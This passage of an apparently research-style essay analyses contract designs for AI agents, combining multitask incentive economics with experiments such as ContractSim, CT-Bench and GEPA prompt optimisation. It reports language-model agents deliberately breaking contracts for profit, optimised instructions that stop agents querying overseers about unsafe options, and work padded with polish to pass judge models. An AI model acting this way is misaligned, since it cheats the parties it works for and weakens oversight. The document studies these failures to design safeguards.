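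Suppliers are in a different position because a customer can still withhold a payment after the last delivery. A supplier gains from breaching only when the remaining payments are worth less than the ingredients it would have to buy. In one game, an Opus 5 supplier delivered everything until that point and then stopped.

The difficulty of keeping the contracts does not explain the breaches. In the environments with random prices and losses, breaches were about as common when a careful supplier had a 95 per cent chance of meeting the terms as when it had a 55 per cent chance.

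The contract's setting seems to have mattered for at least one model. Sajja and colleagues rewrote the catering game as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, keeping the quantities and probabilities the same. Averaged over both roles, Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breaches was 32 per cent in catering, 44 per cent in hotel cleaning and 57 per cent in AI hosting. Gemini's rate stayed between 23 and 27 per cent. The sums were also 100 times as large for cleaning and 1,000 times as large for hosting, so Opus's increase could come from the larger amounts or the change of business. Either way, a value of s measured in one market may not hold in another.

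### How the study identified deliberate breaches

An agent may break a contract because it has run out of an ingredient such as mozzarella, which isn't evidence of a weak motive to comply. To separate such breaches from deliberate ones, Sajja and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agent's reasoning from the week of its first breach, along with its history of orders, deliveries and payments. Opus 5.5 gave each breach one of three labels. A breach was deliberate if the agent knowingly did less than it owed for profit. It was a planning failure if the agent meant to comply but lacked the ingredients or cash, or if its action didn't match its plan. It was a misreading if the agent wrongly believed that the contract allowed the action.

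Averaged over the three models, Opus 5.5 judged 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches and 55.6 per cent of suppliers' breaches to be deliberate. The customer figure is unsurprising because paying takes no planning, so a customer that fails to pay has usually decided not to. Gemini breached in 16.1 per cent of its games as a supplier, but only 8 of its 180 games, or about 4 per cent, contained a deliberate breach. As a customer, it deliberately broke about 43 per cent of its contracts.

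These labels are preliminary. One model assigned them in a single pass, and they depend on the agent's written reasoning accurately reflecting why it acted. Sajja and colleagues left out 63 of Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because there was no usable reasoning for them. The pattern of withheld final payments suggests that most of those were deliberate too.

### What an added sentence can change

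Adding an instruction to the prompt greatly reduced the breach rate, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. One version told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it wouldn't have to. Another told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. A program that always tries to comply still breaches in 2.8 per cent of its games as a supplier through bad luck, so there was almost no room to improve on the lowest rate.

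The warning about future contracts was empty, because each game began with a fresh agent and no later contract depended on the result. It still worked, but it worsened results for whoever the agent represented. With both instructions in place, customers' results fell towards those of the rule-following program, and suppliers' results fell well below the program's.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) and *Artificial Effort* found that promises of money in the prompt had no such effect. Su gave models 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, and told some of them that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". With a fixed model and token budget, the rate of correct answers went from 90.0 to 86.7 per cent, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). However, the models already solved nearly all the tasks in three of the four categories,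 so a bonus could have made a difference only on the 15 scheduling tasks.

The models in *Artificial Effort* had much more room to improve. It tested 23 models on eight tasks, 20 times each, and average accuracy under a neutral prompt ranged from 100 per cent on addition to 25 per cent on small sudokus. Offering pay for each correct answer made no detectable difference, and neither did asking the models to act like human participants. But the experiment capped every answer at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and set the models with adjustable reasoning to "high". These settings fixed most of what effort means for a language model, so the models could not respond to the offer of pay by using more tokens than the cap allowed.

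The results from ContractSim and these two experiments are compatible. An agent can make or withhold a payment equally easily, and a sentence about consequences can change which it prefers. Solving a sudoku depends mostly on ability and budget, which a sentence doesn't change. Su also tried changing the resources instead of the wording, by using a stronger model with a larger token budget, checking the answers and allowing a retry. Success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the price-weighted cost.

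Both bonus experiments measured accuracy on answers that a program could check, so they don't show what a bonus does to unchecked work.

For human workers, s changes slowly and an employer has limited influence over it. An AI agent's operator can raise or lower s with a line in the prompt, and "maximise your profit", which lowers it, is an ordinary business instruction. Sajja and colleagues found high breach rates in agents given exactly that instruction, so their results are a better guide to how agents behave for a profit-seeking operator than to what training alone has produced. Because the prompt affects s and the beneficiary usually can't see it, an attestation of the agent's instructions is more useful than it would be if training alone determined s.

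### Whether enforcement weakens the motive itself

So far the contract model has treated s as fixed. If strict enforcement also makes an agent care less about everything else, s falls as α rises. The simplest assumption is

s = s₀ − ηα,

where α is enforcement strength again, s₀ is the motive without enforcement, and η measures how quickly enforcement erodes it. Putting this into the earlier expression for effort on the unverifiable term gives

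e₂ = (s₀ − (γ + η)α)/(1 − γ²).

Erosion therefore adds to γ in the numerator, and the two would be hard for an observer to tell apart. A translator who gets less careful under a strict deadline might be short of time or might have stopped caring. One test is to increase the budget, which brings γ close to zero, so any remaining fall in care would come from η. Another is to remove the deadline, which should end a shortage of time immediately, while a weakened motive might take longer to recover.

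If η is positive, enforcement can do harm even when the tasks don't compete. With γ = 0, s₀ = 0.6 and η = 0.2, full-strength enforcement lowers e₂ from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the performer has all the time and tokens it could use.

The closest evidence on η for AI agents comes from CT-Bench, a board game introduced in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of the same model each try to cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and they must give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they step onto. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so on many boards they need each other's chips. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5.

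Players can promise to pay for each other's moves on squares of the wrong colour. Nobody enforces these promises, and breaking one saves a chip worth 5 points. In some games the players could also negotiate an enforced contract before the first move. There were two main kinds:

- In a programmatic contract, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares, and both players had to accept the list. A program then transferred the chips automatically, and a player who lacked a promised chip scored zero.
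- In a natural-language contract, the negotiation itself was the contract. The judge model reread it at every turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move. If it did, the transfer was again automatic.

A contract could cover some squares while the players relied on unenforced promises for others, roughly as in an agreement where only some terms are verifiable.

| Result | No contract | Programmatic contract | Natural-language contract |
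|---|---|---|---|
| Both players finished, on boards where each needed the other | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Joint reward as a share of the maximum, all boards | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Unenforced promises broken, all boards | 32% | 29% | 33% |

With programmatic contracts, players made 38 per cent fewer unenforced arrangements. This doesn't necessarily mean that stronger enforcement on some squares diverted them from voluntary cooperation, because they now got many of the chips through contracts that they had previously got through promises, and they earned more together. Similarly, a couple who set up a standing order for the rent will promise each other the rent less often without becoming less reliable.

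The share of promises that players broke is better evidence about the motive, because if enforcement had made the agents care less about their word, they should have broken more of the promises they still made. That share hardly changed. The three rates are within a few percentage points of each other, with margins of error of 5 to 8 points, so a small effect in either direction is possible. The individual models show no consistent pattern. Between no contract and a programmatic contract, the rate fell from 23 to 17 per cent for GPT-4.1, rose from 1 to 7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed at 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

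This comparison is weakened by the players' choice of what to put in the contract. They may have included the promises that were most tempting to break and left the easy ones unenforced. The rate at which they broke unenforced promises would then have fallen even if nobody's motive to keep them had changed, and this fall could hide some erosion of that motive.

### Why natural-language contracts did worse than none

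The most worrying result in CT-Bench is that both players finished less often with natural-language contracts than with no contract at all. Faulty enforcement doesn't seem to be the reason, since the judge model was wrong about only three of the 1,155 moves it approved under these contracts.

On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, programmatic and natural-language contracts both covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players had to arrange the rest as they went along. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 of them under programmatic contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language contracts. When a model declined to make an arrangement, it cited the existing contract in its reasoning as the justification in 74 per cent of cases with a programmatic contract and 94 per cent with a natural-language one.

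Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language contract. A likely reason is that missing squares are easy to spot in a list, while a long, friendly negotiation leaves the impression that everything is settled. The loss doesn't depend on broken promises, because natural-language contracts still cut the joint reward on these boards from 0.93 to 0.64 in a version of the game where players swap chips on the spot and nobody has to trust a promise.

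An enforced agreement can thus reduce voluntary cooperation if the parties overestimate what it covers, even when effort is not scarce and goodwill has not declined. Neither γ nor η represents this effect. An easy precaution might be to state in the contract what it leaves out.

A third kind of contract had a small effect in the other direction. It let a player promise its partner up to 20 points, payable when the promising player reached the goal, and the program enforced the payment. At squares next to the goal, where one player could block the other after securing its own path, the rate of broken promises fell from 30 to 21 per cent. Enforcing the payment made players more likely to keep their other promises, because a player who was owed points now also needed its partner to reach the goal.

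CT-Bench used models that were old for 2026, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. It ran one game per board for each model and contract, except that GPT-4.1 played each board five times. The models played only against copies of themselves, but the two sides in the travel contract would probably use different models, which might not recognise each other's patterns of behaviour.

Estimating η requires changing the enforcement of one term while keeping the other terms fixed, and none of the experiments in this section does this. CT-Bench could do it with a small change: the researchers would write the promises themselves, choose half of them at random for automatic execution, and count how often the players kept the other half. They could then compare the result with games in which the program executed none of the promises. Because the players could no longer choose which promises to leave unenforced,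 the comparison would show whether enforcing some promises weakens the motive to keep the rest.

### When a good score no longer needs the help

Malenfant's game also provides some evidence about the slower route, in which selecting for a checkable result changes an agent's habits. After the main tests, Malenfant ran GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to get a higher score. The score counted the agents' results and subtracted a penalty for each query.

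For the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent while querying fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. The rewritten instructions relied on a shortcut. In this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so an agent could take the second-best without asking anybody. As long as this pattern held, querying was unnecessary and dropping it was a real improvement.

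Malenfant then kept the rewritten instructions and changed the pattern. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. The agents never went back to querying. With its original instructions, Muse queried in more than 85 per cent of cases in both versions and succeeded in 89 and 100 per cent respectively. Optimising for the checked result had therefore removed a habit the agents later needed.

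A beneficiary who looked only at results could not have predicted this failure. For Claude Opus 4.8, the method produced three sets of instructions that all reached 100 per cent success in the original game. One set queried every time, and the other two almost never did. After the pattern changed, the first set still succeeded every time, while the other two failed in the same way as Muse.

GEPA changes only the prompt, so an operator can undo the damage by deleting a few paragraphs from it. The damage would be much harder to reverse if training on a similar score had changed the model's weights.

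Malenfant also developed an alternative, CREDIT, which tests each set of instructions on groups of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options. No rule based on appearance can solve a whole group, so instructions that let the agent skip the query score badly. With each of the three sets of instructions that CREDIT produced for it, Muse always queried and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe.

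## Contract designs that protect the terms that cannot be checked

Malenfant's CREDIT kept agents querying by changing the score they worked towards. Parties to a contract can rarely retrain the performer, but they can decide how strongly to enforce the checkable term, what else to measure, who does which task and how much the performer knows about the checks. Economists have studied at least six such designs.

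The calculations below continue the earlier translator example, with γ at 0.5, s at 0.6, each unit of effort worth 1 to the client, and a perfect check on punctuality. The parties could reach a surplus of 0.81 by adjusting the deadline bonus alone. If they could also enforce faithfulness perfectly, they would reach 1.31, so protecting the unverifiable term is worth at most 0.50.

### Enforcing the checkable term less

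The simplest design lowers α, which in the numerical case means paying half of what punctuality is worth. Sometimes the best contract leaves the verifiable term out. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when a contract can't enforce everything that matters, the parties often do best to leave out some terms it could enforce.

Two AI agents can do this easily. The firm's agent could replace a $200 penalty for missing a noon deadline with a deduction of $5 for each hour late, or it could move the deadline to Monday. Moving the deadline is more reliable when the translator will meet any deadline it is given, because the effort needed to finish on time then depends on the date, not on the size of the penalty.

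This design relies entirely on the residual motive. In the numerical case, it beats full enforcement only if s is above about 0.37. If the translator's operator has told its agent to maximise profit, relaxing the deadline may make the translation late without making it more faithful.

The design can also fail because of the translator's other clients. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that predicting how strong an incentive should be requires knowing all of the performer's tasks. If an agency has ten clients and one of them drops its penalty for lateness, the agency may spend the time this frees on the other nine.

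Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an alternative to weak incentives, letting the performer own the value that nobody can measure. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the store to raise this month's sales reduces the value of their own asset, so the chain can safely give the franchisee strong incentives to sell. A salaried manager would lose nothing by doing the same, so the chain has to keep the manager's sales incentives weak.

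A translation agency can't own the contract it translates for a client, but it could give a two-year warranty against losses from mistranslation. The warranty would work only if someone could later show that the translation caused the loss. Like ownership, it would also put considerable risk on the agency. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that ownership suits performers who are not too risk-averse and assets whose value doesn't fluctuate much.

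### Adding a measure of the missing term

Instead of weakening one incentive, the parties can look for a measure of the other term, even a poor one. A measure can be poor because it is noisy, so that the score varies for reasons the performer doesn't control, or because it is misaligned, so that the score rewards something other than what the beneficiary values. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit George Baker with a model in which a misaligned measure leads the performer to misallocate effort, which makes weaker incentives optimal even if the performer doesn't mind risk.

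Feltham and Xie derived a formula in 1994 that covers both faults, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits it into separate factors. Let d₁ and d₂ be what a unit of each effort is worth to the beneficiary, and let y₁ and y₂ be how much a unit of each adds to the score. Suppose for now that the tasks don't compete and the performer has no residual motive. The best linear contract then achieves a share of the ideal surplus equal to alignment × precision, where

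alignment = (d₁y₁ + d₂y₂)² / ((d₁² + d₂²)(y₁² + y₂²))

precision = (y₁² + y₂²) / (y₁² + y₂² + rσ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the performer's risk aversion. Alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between two arrows, one representing the values and the other the score's responses. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose punctuality and faithfulness are equally valuable, so d is (1, 1). A perfect clock responds only to punctuality, so y is (1, 0). Its precision is 1 and its alignment is ½, so the contract achieves 50 per cent of the ideal surplus, which is the most any clock can achieve. A client's rough overall grade responds equally to both, so y is (1, 1) and its alignment is 1. If rσ² is 1, the grade's precision is two-thirds and the contract achieves 67 per cent. The grade is better than the clock until rσ² exceeds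 2.

Budde adds that alignment depends on the performer's costs as well as on the measure, because what matters is how closely the effort a measure produces resembles the effort the beneficiary wants. In his example, the beneficiary values only the first of two tasks, but the measure counts both equally. The formula above gives an alignment of ½. But if the tasks are cost complements, the performer should ideally do some of the second task because it makes the first easier. The measure then produces nearly the right mix of effort, and its true alignment is ¾.

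#### A judge model as the added measure

A judge model can grade faithfulness, as the expert in the travel contract rated hotels, but it may also respond to polish, such as smooth phrasing and confident notes, which is worth nothing to the client. Let each unit of effort on polish add p to the score, against 1 for each unit on faithfulness, and let the contract pay β for each point. Polishing costs half the square of the effort and doesn't compete with the other tasks, so the translator polishes up to βp. If the parties also choose the best α for each β, which is 1 − γ(1 − β), the surplus is

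1.31 − ½(1 − β)² − ½β²p².

The second term is the loss from rewarding faithfulness too little, and the third is the loss from effort wasted on polish. The best β is 1/(1 + p²), which equals the judge's alignment.

| Judge | Alignment | Best β | Best α | Surplus at the best rates | Surplus if β and α are both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | – |
| Ignores polish (p = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
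| Counts polish equally (p = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Counts polish double (p = 2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.91 | −0.69 |

Even the worst of these judges is useful if the contract puts little weight on its opinion. Using the judge also lets the parties enforce the deadline more strongly, because the translator loses something by neglecting faithfulness. But the judge does harm once β exceeds twice the best value. A client that mistook the last judge for a perfect one would be far better off without it.

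Noise adds rσ² to p² in the formula for β, so noise and bias call for the same caution, though they have different remedies. Averaging the scores of five judges reduces random error, but it doesn't change p if all five like smooth phrasing.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose judge models for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Because a payment program can't evaluate the meaning of complex work, an AI judge would check the output against the contract's constraints and return a verdict of pass or fail, which the program would carry out. They warn that judges need robust protection against manipulation, and they want judges to come from independent bodies and undergo strict performance assessments. For high-consequence tasks, they also suggest that the performer deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer verified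 that it acted maliciously or negligently.

With a pass-or-fail verdict, the incentive to take care is the fee multiplied by how much care raises the chance of passing. Suppose the fee is $300 and the judge passes 95 per cent of careful translations and 15 per cent of careless ones. Care then raises the translator's expected fee by $240. If a little polish raises the pass rate for careless translations to 85 per cent, care adds only $30, even though the judge still passes 95 per cent of careful ones. Assessments of a judge should therefore include bad work by agents that gain from passing.

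The judge model's accuracy in the CT-Bench board game is weak evidence about p for a judge of quality. The model was almost always right about the moves it approved, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a particular move, which is much easier than deciding whether a translation is faithful. The players also weren't submitting work designed to get past the judge.

A client could instead buy more measures that don't need a judge, such as counts of defined terms or of missing cross-references. Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* compares investing in extra measures with delegating the evaluation to a supervisor, when the performer is risk-neutral but short of money. Delegation is better whenever the free measure is sufficiently misaligned. The free checks on a translation cover only time, format and numbering, so this result favours a judge over more counts,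 provided that Thiele's supervisor adequately represents a judge model.

#### The beneficiary as judge

A bonus can also depend on the client's own opinion of the work, but no court can enforce such a bonus, so the client has to want to keep the promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) that better objective measures can eliminate this motive.

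Suppose a client has promised a translator a $50 bonus for careful work and expects to give the same translator four more jobs. If the client keeps its promise, it gains $100 from each of those jobs after paying the bonus. If it breaks the promise, it can rely only on checkable terms and gains $60 from each. Keeping the $50 would therefore cost it 4 × $40, or $160, so it pays the bonus. If better machine checks raise the gain from checkable terms alone to $90 per job, breaking the promise costs only $40. A selfish client would then keep the $50, and a translator who foresees this won't do careful work for the bonus.

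Baker and colleagues also find that better checks can have the opposite effect. If the checks raise the value of the continuing relationship more than the value of the fallback, the client has more to lose by cheating, and the contract can give more weight to the client's opinion. Proofs and attestation between AI agents could therefore strengthen or weaken voluntary bonuses, depending on how well the parties could manage without each other's goodwill.

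### Auditing the hard term after good results on the easy one

A bilingual lawyer can assess a translation better than most judge models could, but is too expensive for every job, so the parties have to decide when to call the lawyer. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) recommends auditing the less tangible work only after high performance on the visible tasks. Here, that means the lawyer would check translations that arrive on time and with correct numbering. Many clients would instead call the lawyer when something else looks wrong, such as a late file with broken numbering.

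A small extension of the model shows why. Let the chance of an audit rise in proportion to e₁, and let an audited translator receive a bonus in proportion to e₂. The expected bonus is ke₁e₂, where k measures its size, and the stopping conditions become

e₁ + (γ − k)e₂ = α and e₂ + (γ − k)e₁ = s.

The audit bonus subtracts k from γ. Good work on punctuality now makes faithfulness more profitable because it makes an audit more likely. When k equals γ, the two effects cancel, and e₂ stays at 0.6 however strong the deadline bonus is. The best α is then 0.7, with a surplus of 1.03 before audit costs. At full-strength enforcement, the surplus is 0.98, compared with 0.64 without audits. The scheme is worthwhile if the audits cost less than about 0.22 per job on average.

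Auditing after poor results would have the opposite effect on γ. A translator could make an audit less likely by being punctual, so each extra unit of punctuality would reduce the reward for faithfulness.

Sinclair-Desgagné proves that his scheme is optimal under two conditions. The first, a technical condition on the monitoring, is that the likelihood function of the results is separable. The second is that the performer's prudence, a measure of how strongly someone prefers upside risk to downside risk, is more than three times their risk aversion. He calls these assumptions plausible, but the second is demanding. It always fails with the exponential utility that Holmstrom and Milgrom use, where prudence equals risk aversion, and with logarithmic utility, where prudence is twice risk aversion. The audits may still help such a performer's client, as in the example above, but the theorem doesn't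 establish that they are the best scheme.

An AI agent often works for several clients who want different things. *Incentives in Common Agency* extends audits of this kind to this case. If the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as it gets richer, the clients will coordinate their incentives, and the agent will treat its tasks as complements.

#### When the second opinion costs as much as it saves

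*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies a client that buys code from an AI service and can't see which model wrote it. Compiling the code gives a rough signal at almost no cost, and hiring a skilled programmer to inspect it gives a better one. The contract specifies which signals lead to an inspection and what the client pays after each result.

A valuable deal can be worth nothing to the client if the work is expensive to check. Suppose good work costs the performer 1 and is worth 2 to the client, leaving a gain of 1 to share. The free signal is the same for good and bad work, and an inspection costs 1. Without an inspection, the performer has no reason to do good work. With one, the client pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, which together equal the work's full value.

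The client can reduce the average cost of inspection by inspecting jobs at random and paying more for good work when it does inspect. If it inspects one job in ten and pays 10 for good work, the performer still expects to receive 1, and the average inspection cost falls to 0.1, which leaves the client with 0.9. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 leaves the client with 0.99. Garbuz and colleagues prove that there is no best contract, because the client can always do better by inspecting less and promising more. In practice, the performer would stop believing the promise or refuse to gamble on it.

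They restore a solution by restricting the client in either of two ways. It may be unable to commit itself to a probability of inspection, or it may be forbidden to pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. The second rule turns the inspection bonus into a penalty for bad work. Suppose that careful translation costs the agency an extra $10 and a lawyer's check costs $40. If the client inspects with probability q and pays nothing for work found careless, the fee must be at least 10/q to make care worthwhile. The client's expected cost is

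10/q + 40q,

which is lowest at q = ½. It then pays a fee of $20 and spends $20 on checks on average, a total of $40, compared with $50 if it inspected every job. In Garbuz and colleagues' own example, though, the same rule makes certain inspection the best choice and leaves the client with nothing again.

Two AI agents could automate this. Once the file passes the checks on delivery time, format and numbering, an escrow program draws a random number to determine whether an audit is due and, if so, sends ten clauses to the lawyer. The program keeps the client from skipping the audit to save money, and the amount in escrow limits the bonus the client can promise. Finding the best contract is computationally hard in general, but Garbuz and colleagues show that it is tractable when the performer has only a few possible actions, such as choosing among three models.

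The design fails if the inspector is no better than the judge models, or if the performer can influence the inspector. It also doesn't work for terms that even an expert can't assess from the finished work, such as whether the travel agency's agent ignored a commission when choosing between two good hotels.

### Giving the tasks to different performers

If a translator responsible for both punctuality and faithfulness neglects faithfulness to be punctual, the beneficiary can hire two performers instead. In the numerical case, one performer handles only the checkable task and can work at full strength, with α = 1, while the other handles the unverifiable task for a fixed fee. The surplus is 1.28, the same as if γ were zero and nearly as high as with perfect enforcement of both terms.

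Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse how to divide many small tasks between two identical performers. In their model, the two should never share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear the risk from its measurement error. One should do all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. The one with the hard-to-measure tasks should also have less work and weaker incentives.

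The second conclusion follows because tasks that compete for the same performer's attention need equally strong incentives, so if one task is hard to measure, the beneficiary must weaken the incentives for all the others. Grouping the hard-to-measure tasks together confines the problem to one job. The beneficiary does best by giving the two performers very different jobs, even though they have the same abilities.

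The main limitation Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge in their model is that some tasks can't be separated, such as producing a high output and maintaining its quality. They also acknowledge that the model ignores complementary tasks, where separation is a mistake. In the numerical case with γ at −0.5, a single performer can generate a surplus of 2.94, while two generate only 1.28.

Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing, so dividing work among agents is cheaper than dividing it among people. The family could pay one agent a fixed fee to compile a shortlist of hotels and hire another to make the bookings under the contract's clauses. The first agent would not have to obtain a visa or prove that it kept to the budget. For the translation, a separate agent could check the numbering and format, but the deadline applies to the translation itself, so the translating agent would still have to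 meet it.

Any scarce resource the agents share also has to be divided between them. If one operator runs both agents on a single budget, it can still move tokens from the shortlist to the bookings when the bookings pay better. To prevent this, the beneficiary would need a different operator or a separate, prepaid budget for each agent. The agent with the unmeasured task also needs some motive besides pay, because a fixed fee gives it no reason to search.

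Some jobs consist of one indivisible decision. *misaligned agents* (2026) considers choosing the performer by its bias when a manager's only task is to allocate resources. Compared with a perfectly aligned manager, a misaligned one leads the firm to weaken incentives further on the poorly measured dimension and strengthen them on the well-measured one. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Prendergast, in which an organisation gives each task to someone whose bias suits it. With an AI agent, the operator could create a suitable bias by adding a line to the prompt, such as one to put fidelity before everything else, and an attestation could show the client that the line was there.

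### Forbidding activities that compete

An employer who can't reward careful work can still ban competing activities, so the worker gives up less by putting effort into the job, including the part that nobody checks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom ask which private activities an employer should allow. They assume that the employer can ban an activity but can't limit the time spent on it. For example, a ban on personal calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of the day. The employee earns α per hour at the main job, where an hour is worth 1 to the employer. Every hour on a side activity comes out of the main job, so the employee continues the side activity until its next hour is worth only α to the employee.

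Suppose an hour of the main job is worth 1, and an hour of the side activity is worth 1.5 to the employee at first, falling steadily to α in the last hour. The average hour of the activity is then worth (1.5 + α)/2. If α is above 0.5, this exceeds 1 and the employer should allow the activity. If α is 0.2, the average hour is worth 0.85, and the employer should ban the activity even though its first hours are worth more than the main job, because an employee with weak incentives would carry on with it for too long.

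Freedom and strong incentives should therefore go together. A salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom during business hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, and Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret many bureaucratic rules as a response to the difficulty of measuring the work. Such restrictions suit a contract that keeps α low to protect an unverifiable term.

Their analysis treats the main job as a single task, so it doesn't show how the employee would divide the time freed by a ban on outside work. In the translator model, suppose that outside work takes 0.3 units of effort and competes with punctuality and faithfulness as strongly as those two tasks compete with each other. Banning it raises effort on punctuality and faithfulness by 0.1 each. If the translator has no residual motive, effort on faithfulness stays at zero and only effort on punctuality rises.

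An AI agent's main alternative to spending tokens on a job may be to leave them unspent, because the operator then keeps the money. Banning other work wouldn't prevent this. The client could prepay for a token budget that the operator can't use elsewhere or turn into cash, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early. Requiring only a minimum number of tokens would be weaker, since the operator could fill the quota with meaningless text.

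Banning commissions from hotels would remove another competing incentive, unless the agency accepted a different favour instead.

### Concealing which measures will count

Students who don't know the exam questions have a reason to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service tests in 1830, according to *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018). The paper also cites critics of hospital targets in England, who recommended more randomness in assessment, and American law schools that tried to rise in a published ranking with known weights by creating jobs for their own graduates.

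Ederer and colleagues analyse a performer with two measurable tasks who knows which one is easier, while the beneficiary doesn't. The beneficiary wants effort balanced between the tasks, but under a transparent linear contract the performer concentrates too much on the easier one. Ederer and colleagues therefore let the beneficiary commit to choosing at random between two payment rules, one favouring each task, without telling the performer which was chosen. A risk-averse performer then balances its effort so that its pay doesn't depend too heavily on the draw.

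A simplified version shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a coin toss decides which task earns 1 per unit, while the other earns nothing, and the second task costs δ more per unit than the first. The performer's average pay depends only on its total effort. If it puts D more units into the easier task, it saves δD/2 in cost, but its pay now varies by D/2 in either direction, which it values at a loss of about ½r(D/2)². The best D is

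2δ/r.

With δ = 0.1 and r = 1, D is 0.2, so a performer with a total effort of 2 puts 1.1 into the easier task and 0.9 into the other. With r = 0.1, D is 2, and the performer puts all the effort into the easier task.

Concealment exposes the performer to risk, for which the beneficiary has to pay. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than their random one in any of three situations:

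- The performer has no private information about its preferences between the tasks.
- It is not risk-averse enough for the random contract to make it work on both tasks.
- The beneficiary has too little need for a balance.

They also identify three environments in which the random contract, with well-chosen weights, beats every transparent one. In the first, the performer has only a slight private preference. In the second, it is very risk-averse and its measured results contain little noise. In the third, the noise is small or affects both measures in nearly the same way, so spreading rewards over two measures would do little to reduce risk.

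The condition on risk aversion is a problem for AI agents because a large company that runs thousands of small jobs probably cares little about the variation in any one fee. A pass mark can partly replace risk aversion. Suppose the contract has 20 clauses, the enforcer will check one at random, and the translator loses a $300 fee if that clause is wrong. Even a risk-neutral translator then gains $15 on average by getting each clause right, so it will be careful with every clause that costs less than $15 to get right.

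If a lawyer has only an afternoon to check a translation, concealing which randomly selected passages will be checked can give the translator a reason to take care over all of them. Concealment cannot protect a term that no one could assess even if it were selected.

Tomašev and colleagues want the operators of agent markets to hide the details of monitoring and oversight from all participating agents. This conflicts with designs like the Airlock, where each party examines the checker before signing because it doesn't trust the other side. The parties can resolve the conflict by publishing the list of possible checks and their probabilities and keeping only the draw secret until the work is delivered. An attested program could make the draw so neither party could predict or influence it.

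### What each design requires the beneficiary to know

The designs differ most in how much they rely on γ and s, which a beneficiary may know only roughly.

| Design | What it needs to know about γ | What it needs to know about s | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker enforcement | Its size, which determines how far to lower α | Whether it is large enough to be worth protecting | Nothing |
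| An added measure | Its size, but less precisely the better the measure is | Nothing, as long as the performer works on both tasks | The measure's alignment and noise |
| Audits after good results | An upper estimate, since the audit bonus has to offset it | That it is above zero, if the bonus only just offsets γ | An affordable expert |
| Different performers | Whether it is positive | That the performer with the unmeasured task has some | Tasks and budgets that can be separated |
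| Banning competing activities | How strongly the banned activity competes with the work | That it is above zero | A ban that the performer can't evade |
| Concealed measures | Very little | Nothing | Risk aversion or a pass mark, and a way to check every term in the draw |

A mistake about γ reduces surplus less when the contract includes some measure of the second term. Suppose the client believes that γ is zero when it is really 0.5, and therefore sets α at 1. Without an added measure, surplus is 0.17 lower than it would be with the best α. With the judge that counts polish equally, at its best β of 0.5, the same mistake reduces surplus by about 0.04.

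Not knowing s matters more when the client is choosing between designs. Weaker enforcement, separate performers and bans all leave the unverifiable term to the performer's own motive, so they achieve little if the performer has none. Added measures, audits and concealed draws give the client some evidence about the term, at a cost, and can work even with a purely selfish performer if the audit bonus is large enough. A client that can see an attested prompt, and has tested the same model on unrewarded work of the same kind, may reasonably choose one of the cheaper designs that rely on s. If the client knows only the operator's name, it has better reason to pay the lawyer to check a few clauses.
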